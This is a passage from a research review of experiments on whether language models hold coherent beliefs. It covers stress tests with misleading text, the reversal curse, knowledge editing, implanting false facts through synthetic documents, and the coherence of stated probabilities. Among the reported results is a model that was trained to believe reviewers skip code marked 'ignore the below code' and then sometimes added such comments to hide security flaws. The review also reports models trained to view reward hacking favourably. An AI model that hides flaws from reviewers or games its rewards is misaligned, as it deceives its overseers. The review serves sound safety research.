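After reading six wrong statements with no speaker, the models kept 33.5% of their correct answers, almost the same share as in the pilot. Naming ordinary people as the speakers did not increase the effect. The last row suggests that part of the effect is disruption rather than persuasion, since the models abandoned a quarter of their correct answers even when the text supported those answers. The match with the pilot is partly a coincidence, because the models had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and Hu and Qu did not select questions that the models always answered correctly. Answers that a model was less confident in at the start changed more often, in 77.3% of cases.

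Rewording may also have caused some of the losses in the main experiment. In all three failures that Xu and colleagues print in full, the question under pressure is worded differently from the one the model first answered. In the railroad question, for instance, the wording changes from the city where the line "originated" to a track "from what city". If the wording changed throughout the experiment, the model could have made some of the errors without any misleading text, through a lack of paraphrase consistency. The test with six correct peers does not rule this out, because those peers gave the model the answer.

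### Coherence or familiarity

NCB counts correct answers to related questions but doesn't check whether the answers can all be true together. The model that denied that Belfast is in Waldo County contradicted its own earlier answer. A model that doesn't know where Marcelo Viana studied hasn't contradicted itself, but its NCB still falls. A model whose answers about a subject were all wrong but consistent with each other would have an NCB of zero. The stress tests cover only facts that the model got right, so they don't show whether a model holds on to wrong answers it gives consistently as firmly as it holds on to correct ones.

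High NCB may therefore mean only that a model has seen a lot of text about the subject. In an appendix that supports this reading, Xu and colleagues had a language model rate each question from 1 to 10 for popularity and for difficulty. The median popularity was about 7 for high-NCB facts and about 4 for low-NCB facts, and the low-NCB facts were also harder. A well-known fact probably appears in more training documents, which could make a model both better at the neighbouring questions and harder to mislead, even if neither causes the other. Separating the two explanations would require comparing high- and low-NCB facts of equal popularity, which the researchers did not do.

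They also recalculated NCB using a random 20% of the neighbours, usually about two questions per fact, and the model was still harder to mislead on the high-NCB facts. The measure can therefore be used with fewer questions. The result also suggests that NCB doesn't depend on detailed connections between facts, since two questions can indicate whether a model is familiar with a subject but can't test much of how its knowledge of that subject is connected.

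In one version of the stress test, knowing the neighbouring facts would help a model for a simpler reason. The researchers created false sources by taking those facts and replacing the right name with the wrong one, so a model that scores well on the facts can recognize the source as false. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) makes a related point about earlier studies, saying that swapping a name produces detectable inconsistencies, whereas writing fluent false text does not. The benefit may not extend to false sources that avoid the neighbouring facts.

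Other research gives mixed support to the familiarity explanation. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements in front of a true one and asked 21 models whether the true one was correct. Some of the added statements were about well-known fictional places such as Bikini Bottom, and others were about places with newly invented names such as Norminsk. The invented names generally made models withdraw more of their correct judgements, often over half. The experiment varied the familiarity of the added statements, so it only indirectly tests whether the familiarity of the true statement matters. But obscure concepts and technical terms recurred among the true statements that models stopped judging correct.

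*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* measures a fact's popularity by Wikipedia page views. When models saw just a question and a document that contradicted their usual answer, Llama was the only model that followed the document less often on popular facts than on obscure ones, and it still followed the document 72% of the time on the popular ones.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) proposes a rival measure that accounts for how strongly a model supports each statement by itself. The researchers trained a probe to estimate this support from the model's internal state. They then combined a statement P that the model appeared to believe with every other statement x that it did not reject, in the form "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these combinations in which support for P stays above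 a threshold, so 880 out of 1,000 gives a stability of 0.88. Unlike NCB, this score does not require the model's other beliefs to be correct.

Dies and colleagues paired statements that had similar support but different stability, and challenged the model on each statement three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more, on average, on the less stable statements. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and entirely below zero in one. This is modest evidence that relations between statements help predict how much a model's confidence will move, beyond the support for each statement alone. But most of the other statements have no bearing on P, since you can't infer much about one city's location from another's. The stability score may therefore partly reflect how the probe reacts to any added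 clause. The same statements also tended to be unusually fragile across models, which Dies and colleagues acknowledge could come from features of the statements themselves. Familiarity could be one such feature.

### When it is reasonable to give way

A model that changes its answer under pressure may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a person is 95% sure of one of two possible answers, and three other people, each right 80% of the time and answering independently, all choose the other one. The odds in favour of the original answer start at 19 to 1, and each disagreement divides them by 4. After three disagreements they are about 0.3 to 1, so the person should switch. A report in *Nature* could also justify changing an answer about an obscure fact.

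This defence does not cover all the failures, because in the versions with true but misleading text, nobody gives a wrong answer for the model to defer to. One model had always named Queen Emma as the co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii, but it named Queen Victoria after reading that Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom. Reasonable deference should also give more weight to several independent people than to one repeated sentence, but Hu and Qu found that repeating a sentence could be more persuasive than adding different speakers.

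A model can also be misled into a wrong answer without losing the fact. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) presented the small model Minerva-7B with falsehoods about 25 facts, each framed in five ways, and the model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly. In 25 of these, the right answer was still among the candidates readable from the model's internal layers, though it was rarely the top one. In such cases, the stress test measures whether the model states the fact it has stored.

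### Training models to resist misleading text

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new knowledge more robust, with a method called Structure-Aware Training. They chose 100 true facts that Qwen2.5-32B had initially got wrong and trained the model in three ways. One baseline used 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers, and another used 10,000 that drew on supporting evidence. Structure-Aware Training started from the model trained on paraphrases and continued as follows:

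1. Make two copies of the model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that learns.
2. Give the teacher a question by itself and record the probabilities of its possible answers.
3. Give the student the same question after a passage of text, which is either about neighbouring facts or an unrelated page from the web.
4. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

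| Training | Accuracy without misleading text | Average accuracy in the stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

Structure-Aware Training achieved nearly twice the accuracy of the best baseline under stress and hardly changed the model's score on school mathematics problems. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the student model had already completed all the paraphrase training before Structure-Aware Training began.

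The method trains the student to give the same answer with and without a passage, which it could learn to do by ignoring the passage. Some passages contain neighbouring facts, but the student never has to answer questions about them, so the method does not directly teach it to connect facts, despite the method's name. Xu and colleagues also do not report whether the student's NCB rose. The gain is therefore evidence that training can make an answer resistant to distraction, but not that the model acquired a more coherent set of beliefs.

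The stress tests also contain no text that corrects a mistake, so a model that ignored everything it read would score very well on them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested conformity-reducing methods with both correct and incorrect peers, and found that as models became more resistant to incorrect peers, they also became less receptive to correct ones. Xu and colleagues similarly warn in their ethics statement that someone could use their method to protect false information from correction.

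## Training a model on a fact and testing what follows from it

Xu and colleagues could not tell why a model had learned some facts along with related ones and others in isolation, because they did not know which training text each fact came from. Other researchers avoid this problem by training a model on a new fact themselves. They know every sentence about that fact in the training data, so they can test which of its consequences the model also learns.

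Because of how language models are trained, a model may learn a fact without learning what follows from it. Training adjusts a model to make each token of a text more probable given the tokens before it, by reducing the sum of −log P(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>) over the text. For example, training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the title more probable after the director's name. The sum has no term for the probability of the name after the title, so the sentence does not directly train the model to answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" The model could give the same answer every time it is asked what Barrington directed, yet have to guess when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time".

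A gap between a fact and its consequences could have at least three causes, and each predicts a different remedy.

| Cause | Questions that should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| One-way storage: the model can reach a fact only from the direction or wording in its training text | Questions that start from the other end of the fact | Training text in the other direction |
| Failure to combine: the model recalls each fact but does not put them together | Questions that need two or more facts | Writing out the steps |
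| Competing answers: the model has stored a new answer beside an old one | Questions that favour the old answer | A weaker old answer |

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a small set of facts about invented celebrities. The name always came before the description in one group of 30 facts, and after it in another. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on new questions about the first two groups, at temperature zero.

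| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers also compared the probabilities the model gave to different names, to check for learning too weak to change its answers. After a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure was not an inability to understand that "A is B" implies "B is A".

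A wrong answer to the reverse question contradicts what the model learned, but "I don't know" does not. The reversal curse is therefore mainly evidence that models fail to infer what follows from a fact they learned. The test also needs facts that can be reversed, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "Mary is a teacher" does not imply that a later question about a teacher is about Mary.

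Berglund and colleagues then looked for the same effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in ordinary training. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in 10 attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. The two percentages understate the gap, because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first.

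This second experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have refused to answer questions about private individuals, but the researchers found the same pattern in Llama models without the training that could cause such refusals.

### How far newer models have overcome it

More training text alone does not remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists even after trillions of tokens because many facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

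In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) still found the effect when they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the part of the fact that comes second in the original text, and reverse questions asked for the part that comes first. Models did worse on the reverse questions unless the researchers offered a choice of answers. This suggests the models could often recognise an answer they could not produce.

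Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers four questions correctly, two direct and two reverse. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but did not know 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The standard for knowledge is much stricter, since a model must pass all four of its tests but only one of two for encoding. A model that passed each of the four independently 93% of the time would not count as knowing 25% of the facts. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know without it, and it helped most with obscure facts and reverse questions.

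Real facts may appear in both orders in the training text, so these results do not show whether a current model can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then training it to reason about what it had learned. With this reasoning, the model largely solved problems that required combining two facts, such as inferring that dogs are warm-blooded from "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded". It did about as well on these problems as when it had all the training text in its prompt. The improvement carried over to a second set of facts that had not been used in the reasoning training.

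Strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer, remained much harder. The model did better than chance by proposing possible answers and checking each one in the direction it had learned. But its checks were unreliable, and it did much worse than when the text was in the prompt. The difference in difficulty helps separate two of the causes in the table. Writing out the steps helps a model combine facts it can already recall, but it helps little when the model can recall the needed fact only in the opposite direction.

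*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on both orders of a fact fixed reversal failures, making accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. But the model may still store the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods that avoid the reversal curse by having the model predict hidden words anywhere in a sentence. The methods succeeded only when training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that a reverse question asks for, and the resulting models' internal states looked more like two separate entries than one shared fact. A model can therefore pass a test of cross-question consistency by learning each answer separately.

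### Facts that a model recalls but does not combine

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) isolates the failure to combine learned facts. The researchers taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts in which the answer to one was the subject of the other. All four recalled the individual facts perfectly, but they did no better than chance on questions that needed both facts if they had to answer without writing any reasoning. They did well when they could write out the steps. One-way storage cannot explain this, because each step used a fact in a direction the models had mastered.

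Research on knowledge editing has produced more mixed results. An editing method changes a model's parameters to alter one stored fact, such as the name of the British prime minister. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the answers to related questions, such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", change as well. Most of its edits are deliberately false. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters in, the edited model should answer Beijing.

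The table gives results for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The methods ROME and MEMIT find where in the model a fact seems to be stored and change it there. A multi-step question counts as answered correctly if the model gets any one of three wordings right.

| | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-step question right | Same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
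| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After editing with MEMIT, the model could recall every fact it needed for 91% of the questions but answered only 7% of them correctly. Part of the problem was that the model already struggled to combine facts. Before editing, it knew all the separate facts but answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly. If it had combined facts as well after editing as before, it would have answered about 37% correctly (0.913 × 40.5%).

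Some of the remaining loss may come from shortcuts. The original answer to the *WALL-E* question is Emeryville, the home of the film studio Pixar, and a model could guess this because *WALL-E*, Pixar and Emeryville appear together in many texts. *WALL-E* has no such association with Beijing. The 40.5% may therefore overstate how well the model combined facts in the first place. Similarly, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) notes that a model trained on the syllogism premises "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might produce "All X include Z" by association alone, which would give wrong answers if "all" were replaced by "some".

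Written reasoning raised the ROME-edited model's score from 7.4% to 19.9%, as expected if the model had been failing to combine facts, but the score remained below its level before editing. The edited fact was probably also less available in the middle of a chain than in a direct question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines one reason for this. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and it may look up the second fact in a chain at a later layer than the first. An edit to an earlier layer would then not affect the second lookup. This is a form of one-way storage, in which the new fact is available at one stage of the computation but not at another.

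In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences, which they call ripple effects. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, for example, Prince should become that man's sibling, and the answer to questions about the professions of Prince's siblings should change. Prince's mother should stay the same. They kept only edits that succeeded when the model was asked directly, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known. Across models, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2, including a third method, MEND.

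| Type of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the edit by a simple rule | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Combines the edit with a fact about the new answer | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Reaches the edited fact through another subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Should not change at all | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The last row covers facts that the model knew before the edit and only had to keep, but it got most of them wrong afterwards. With ROME and MEMIT, its accuracy on these facts was within four points of its accuracy on questions that combined facts. Much of the inconsistency may therefore be damage from the edit, so these results are weak evidence that the model cannot draw conclusions.

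Cohen and colleagues also edited three models with ROME and classified 200 of each model's failures. The models gave the old answer in about 20% to 27% of these failures. In the rest, they declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. This suggests that the old answer surviving the edit was not the main cause of the failures.

The researchers got better results with a much simpler method, which left the model unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. When the fact was in the prompt, the model could work out many consequences that it missed when the fact was edited into its parameters.

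The gap persists in newer work. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found high success on the edited facts but much lower accuracy on multi-step questions, and the difference was larger in smaller models.

### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

Researchers have had more success by imitating ordinary training. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), a post from Anthropic, describes a method that Slocum and colleagues later tested in more depth. Their version works as follows.

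1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which a false fact is true, including background and likely effects.
2. Have a language model think of many kinds of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise them.
3. Fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages help to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

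Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers compared training on synthetic documents with using the most convincing of 20 system prompts and with AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method in the same family as ROME.

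The researchers measured what they call depth of belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, such as the smart-oven code and the bakery budget described earlier. Second, they tested whether it maintained the fact when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Third, they trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and used them to measure how similar the model's internal representation of the fact was to its representations of known facts.

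| Method | Used in related tasks | Withstood challenge | Looked true to a standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | No | Usually |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, except for the least plausible facts | Usually, except for the least plausible facts |

These results depend on another language model's judgement of whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers left out answers too ambiguous to classify, which could make the models' answers look more clear-cut than they were.

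A stricter probe, trained on a mixture of implanted and ordinary facts, could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods. Only the most plausible ones passed as true, namely all of the invented events from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from shortly before. When the probe picks out a falsehood, that does not prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have detected quirks of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

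Slocum and colleagues trained models on a false fact, keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. More variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved their use of it in indirect tests. Too little variety in the training text may therefore be one reason a model can answer a direct question reliably but miss the consequences.

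Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with the rest of its knowledge. A simpler possibility is that varied documents mention more of the fact's consequences. A report on bakery safety that assumes a 450°F oven could teach the model an answer about bakery safety without the model having to infer it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to remove all documents that touch on the subjects of the test questions. However, some effects extended to distant subjects. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

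A change in related answers also means little without a comparison with unrelated ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracked related and unrelated beliefs after training on synthetic documents. A 3-billion-parameter model changed its related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept more of its unrelated beliefs but did not always update the related ones.

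### When the old answer survives

The clearest evidence for competing answers comes from the least plausible facts. Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about the false law of gravity. The model used the false law to solve a physics problem, but when shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one. Slocum and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their own model, which used the false law to solve problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. Repeating only one of these questions could have produced a stable answer that misrepresented what the model believed.

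The original answer may not have survived as a separate memory. A model could also reject the false law because it conflicts with other physics the model has learned, such as the orbits of planets. In both cases, the implanted claim competed with older knowledge, and the strength of that knowledge mattered. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model assigned to each false answer before they implanted the facts. This probability predicted most of the variation in how well the implanting worked, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests.

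A model's actions can likewise differ from its judgements. In another test, Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". A system prompt then told the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. When asked to weigh the claim against the truth, the model nearly always rejected it, but it still sometimes added such comments to its code. Just putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so the model may have been following a suggestion without accepting it.

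Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and extended its reasoning to up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their methods for extending the reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case, the reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the model still settled on 450°F.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a replication of some of Anthropic's results, argues that the main difficulty is measurement. It suggests that a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies, not a single underlying belief that a tester could check. This description fits the gravity model well, but it fits the most plausible implanted facts less well, because they passed nearly every test.

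### How implanted facts may differ from ordinary ones

All these experiments involve facts that a model learned in an unusual way. Berglund and colleagues taught models facts through short, isolated sentences after ordinary training had ended, whereas well-known facts usually appear in training data in many contexts and often in both directions. The near-zero scores therefore probably exaggerate the problem for well-known facts. Experiments with synthetic documents have the opposite bias. Few obscure facts have anything like 40,000 documents written to reinforce them, so an implanted fact may be better connected to the model's other knowledge than an ordinary fact of equal importance.

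The documents' narrow focus can also cause side effects. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several from other studies, including easily detected changes in a model's internal state, a loss of ability and less coherent preferences. This last effect is a problem for anyone using implanted facts to study coherence, because the training itself may make the model less coherent.

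Even when a model learns an isolated fact, its existing associations with that fact may not change. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system to get a high score, as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when trained to do it, as if they had kept the old association between cheating and bad behaviour. The change in what these models said about reward hacking was therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to later training. Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents could predictably create new associations but did not easily override existing ones.

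## Predicting a model's decisions from a single degree of belief

Yes-or-no answers are often too coarse for comparing what a model states with what it does. For example, a doctor may sensibly order a test for a disease the patient probably does not have, because the decision depends on how likely the disease is. Researchers therefore ask models for probabilities and treat the answers as degrees of belief.

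A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability theory, whether or not it is accurate. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Suppose a tester asks a model 30 times how likely it is to rain tomorrow, and 30 times how likely it is not to rain. The model answers 0.6 every time to the first question and 0.5 every time to the second. The model is perfectly self-consistent on each question, but its two answers add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

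The classic objection to such numbers is that they allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a version of this example in which the model treats its probabilities as fair prices. The model pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.10 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

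An early test by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. The researchers asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, separately and in combination. One of their rules was

P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B).

All four models broke rules of this kind, in much the same pattern as people do. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would break this rule by 0.5, even though its answers would never vary and would satisfy the rule about opposites. Satisfying one rule is therefore weak evidence that a model is coherent.

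Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model's incoherent stated probabilities may be regular distortions of coherent ones. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.5 for A or B, and each answer moves one-fifth of the way towards 0.5. The model then states 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the first two add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50.

That distortion would leave the rule about opposites intact, because the two probabilities would move by equal amounts in opposite directions. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports violations of this rule too. For each of 160 texts with three possible labels, Li, He and Li asked for the probability that each label applied and the probability that it did not. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off. They obtained Qwen's probabilities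 in two ways, from the chance that the first token of its answer was "yes" and from a number it wrote out.

| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |

Jev's violations were about five times as large as random variation between repeated calls would produce, so most of the problem was a persistent difference between its answers to different questions. Qwen's sums were too low with one method and too high with the other, so some of the incoherence may come from the method of obtaining the number rather than from anything that guides the model's decisions. Li and colleagues also cite another comparison in which GPT-5 followed the rule about opposites almost perfectly, so the problem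 is not universal.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the incoherence of a whole set of answers by the profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. They asked 15 models 14 overlapping questions about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate session. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the range next to it and 0.8167 to the two together. Buying the first two bets and selling the third, with a third of a dollar on each, guarantees a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents.

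The average profit ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit also equals the largest change that any single probability would need to reach the closest coherent set, so GPT-OSS-120B was within about 0.2 percentage points of coherence on average, while Mistral was about 20 points away. The models differed much less in accuracy. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make incoherence 10 times worse. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they measured the coherence of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its "true" beliefs.

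### Updating and betting

A model's probabilities should also change coherently when it gets new evidence. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the other measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability should have been. The second probability typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least. For every model except GPT-4o, the extra measurements made the predictions less accurate.

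The researchers read these probabilities from a one-letter answer, so the models could not work through a calculation first. Filbry and colleagues found that when the prompt supplied all the probabilities for a simple problem, recent models updated poorly without reasoning but almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires with it. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that updating by rule of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than applying Bayes' theorem exactly. They conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world were wrong, in which case exact calculation would carry the error into the result.

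Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on their stated probabilities. They asked models for the probability of events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as an AI company reaching a certain revenue, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model that thinks an event is 70% likely should bet on it if the market's probability is 50%. No model bet in the direction of its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in most cases.

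The bets were fairly stable. When the goal changed from maximizing expected winnings to maximizing the expected logarithm of winnings, which favours smaller bets, each model's betting directions under the two goals had a correlation of about 85% to 90%. A tester who looked only at the bets would conclude that the model had settled opinions, and would miss that its stated opinions were different.

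Trust in the market would not explain the reversals, although a model might reasonably trust the market more than itself. A model that averaged its own 70% with the market's 50% would arrive at 60% and should still bet on the event, only less. The models may have based their bets on different considerations from those behind their stated probabilities, or the method of obtaining the probabilities may have measured the models' opinions badly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and most could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin.

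### What a stated probability must do to explain a decision

A tester has to assume what a bettor wants in order to say that a bet is wrong. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by using two conditions that a model's stated probability should meet whatever the model's preferences are, provided that the model acts at least roughly rationally on them.

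Their first condition is that the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses to make its decision. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses some of them with it in separate conversations. If half of those it diagnoses have the disease but only a fifth of the others do, the diagnoses contain information missing from the stated 30%.

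The second condition is that, as the stated probability of the disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more useful if the disease is present. For a yes/no decision, the chance of a yes should never fall as the probability rises. The general version, for any number of actions, is called cyclic monotonicity.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks in which a model could diagnose a medical condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of the first condition. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted who had the medical condition from the model's stated probability, with and without its decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error on average by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and by 15% for Llama. The second condition held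 more often. Nine combinations clearly met a strict version of it, six were compatible with a weaker version and one broke it.

A model could fail the first condition without withholding information. If it states 25% in one conversation and 35% in another for the same patient, each number is a noisy report of its degree of belief, so a separate decision will contain some of the information that the noise obscured.

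Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both conditions exactly when its behaviour on the tested cases is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief. A sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass, so they describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the report than to confirming it.

A model can also meet these conditions with incoherent probabilities. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to smoke. If the model puts the chance of smoking at 25% and the chance of illness at 40% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, it should put the overall chance of illness at 25%. Yamin and colleagues tested models on this kind of rule and found that those with the most consistent decisions did not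 necessarily do well.

### One number behind 16 answers

The strongest evidence that models act on something like a degree of belief comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They infer a latent belief, a single unobserved number, from a model's many answers about the same case, then test whether that number predicts the model's other answers. Their statistical model has four parts.

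1. Each case has one unobserved number z between 0 and 1. For a patient, z represents how strongly the language model believes that the patient has kidney disease.
2. Once z is fixed, the responses to different prompts are independent. If the language model tends to screen the same patients that it would bet on, z has to account for the whole connection.
3. When the language model states a probability, the number equals z on average but varies at random. This ties z to the scale of probabilities.
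4. The chance P of a yes to any decision rises with z, according to the formula

log[P/(1 − P)] = α + β log[z/(1 − z)], with β > 0.

Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for every case. If both equal 2, the chance of a yes is 8% when z is 0.1 and 88% when z is 0.5. It passes 50% at z = 0.27, which is the threshold for that decision. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper.

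Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. The models received 16 prompts for each case, all at a temperature of 1. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a choice from five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a yes/no decision. Twelve of the yes/no prompts formed four matched sets of three, like the following set for kidney disease.

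| Form | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
| Error costs | Missing a case is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy patient |

A model that chooses solely to maximize its average result should say yes in all three cases whenever it puts the probability p at 20% or more. For the bet, the expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.2.

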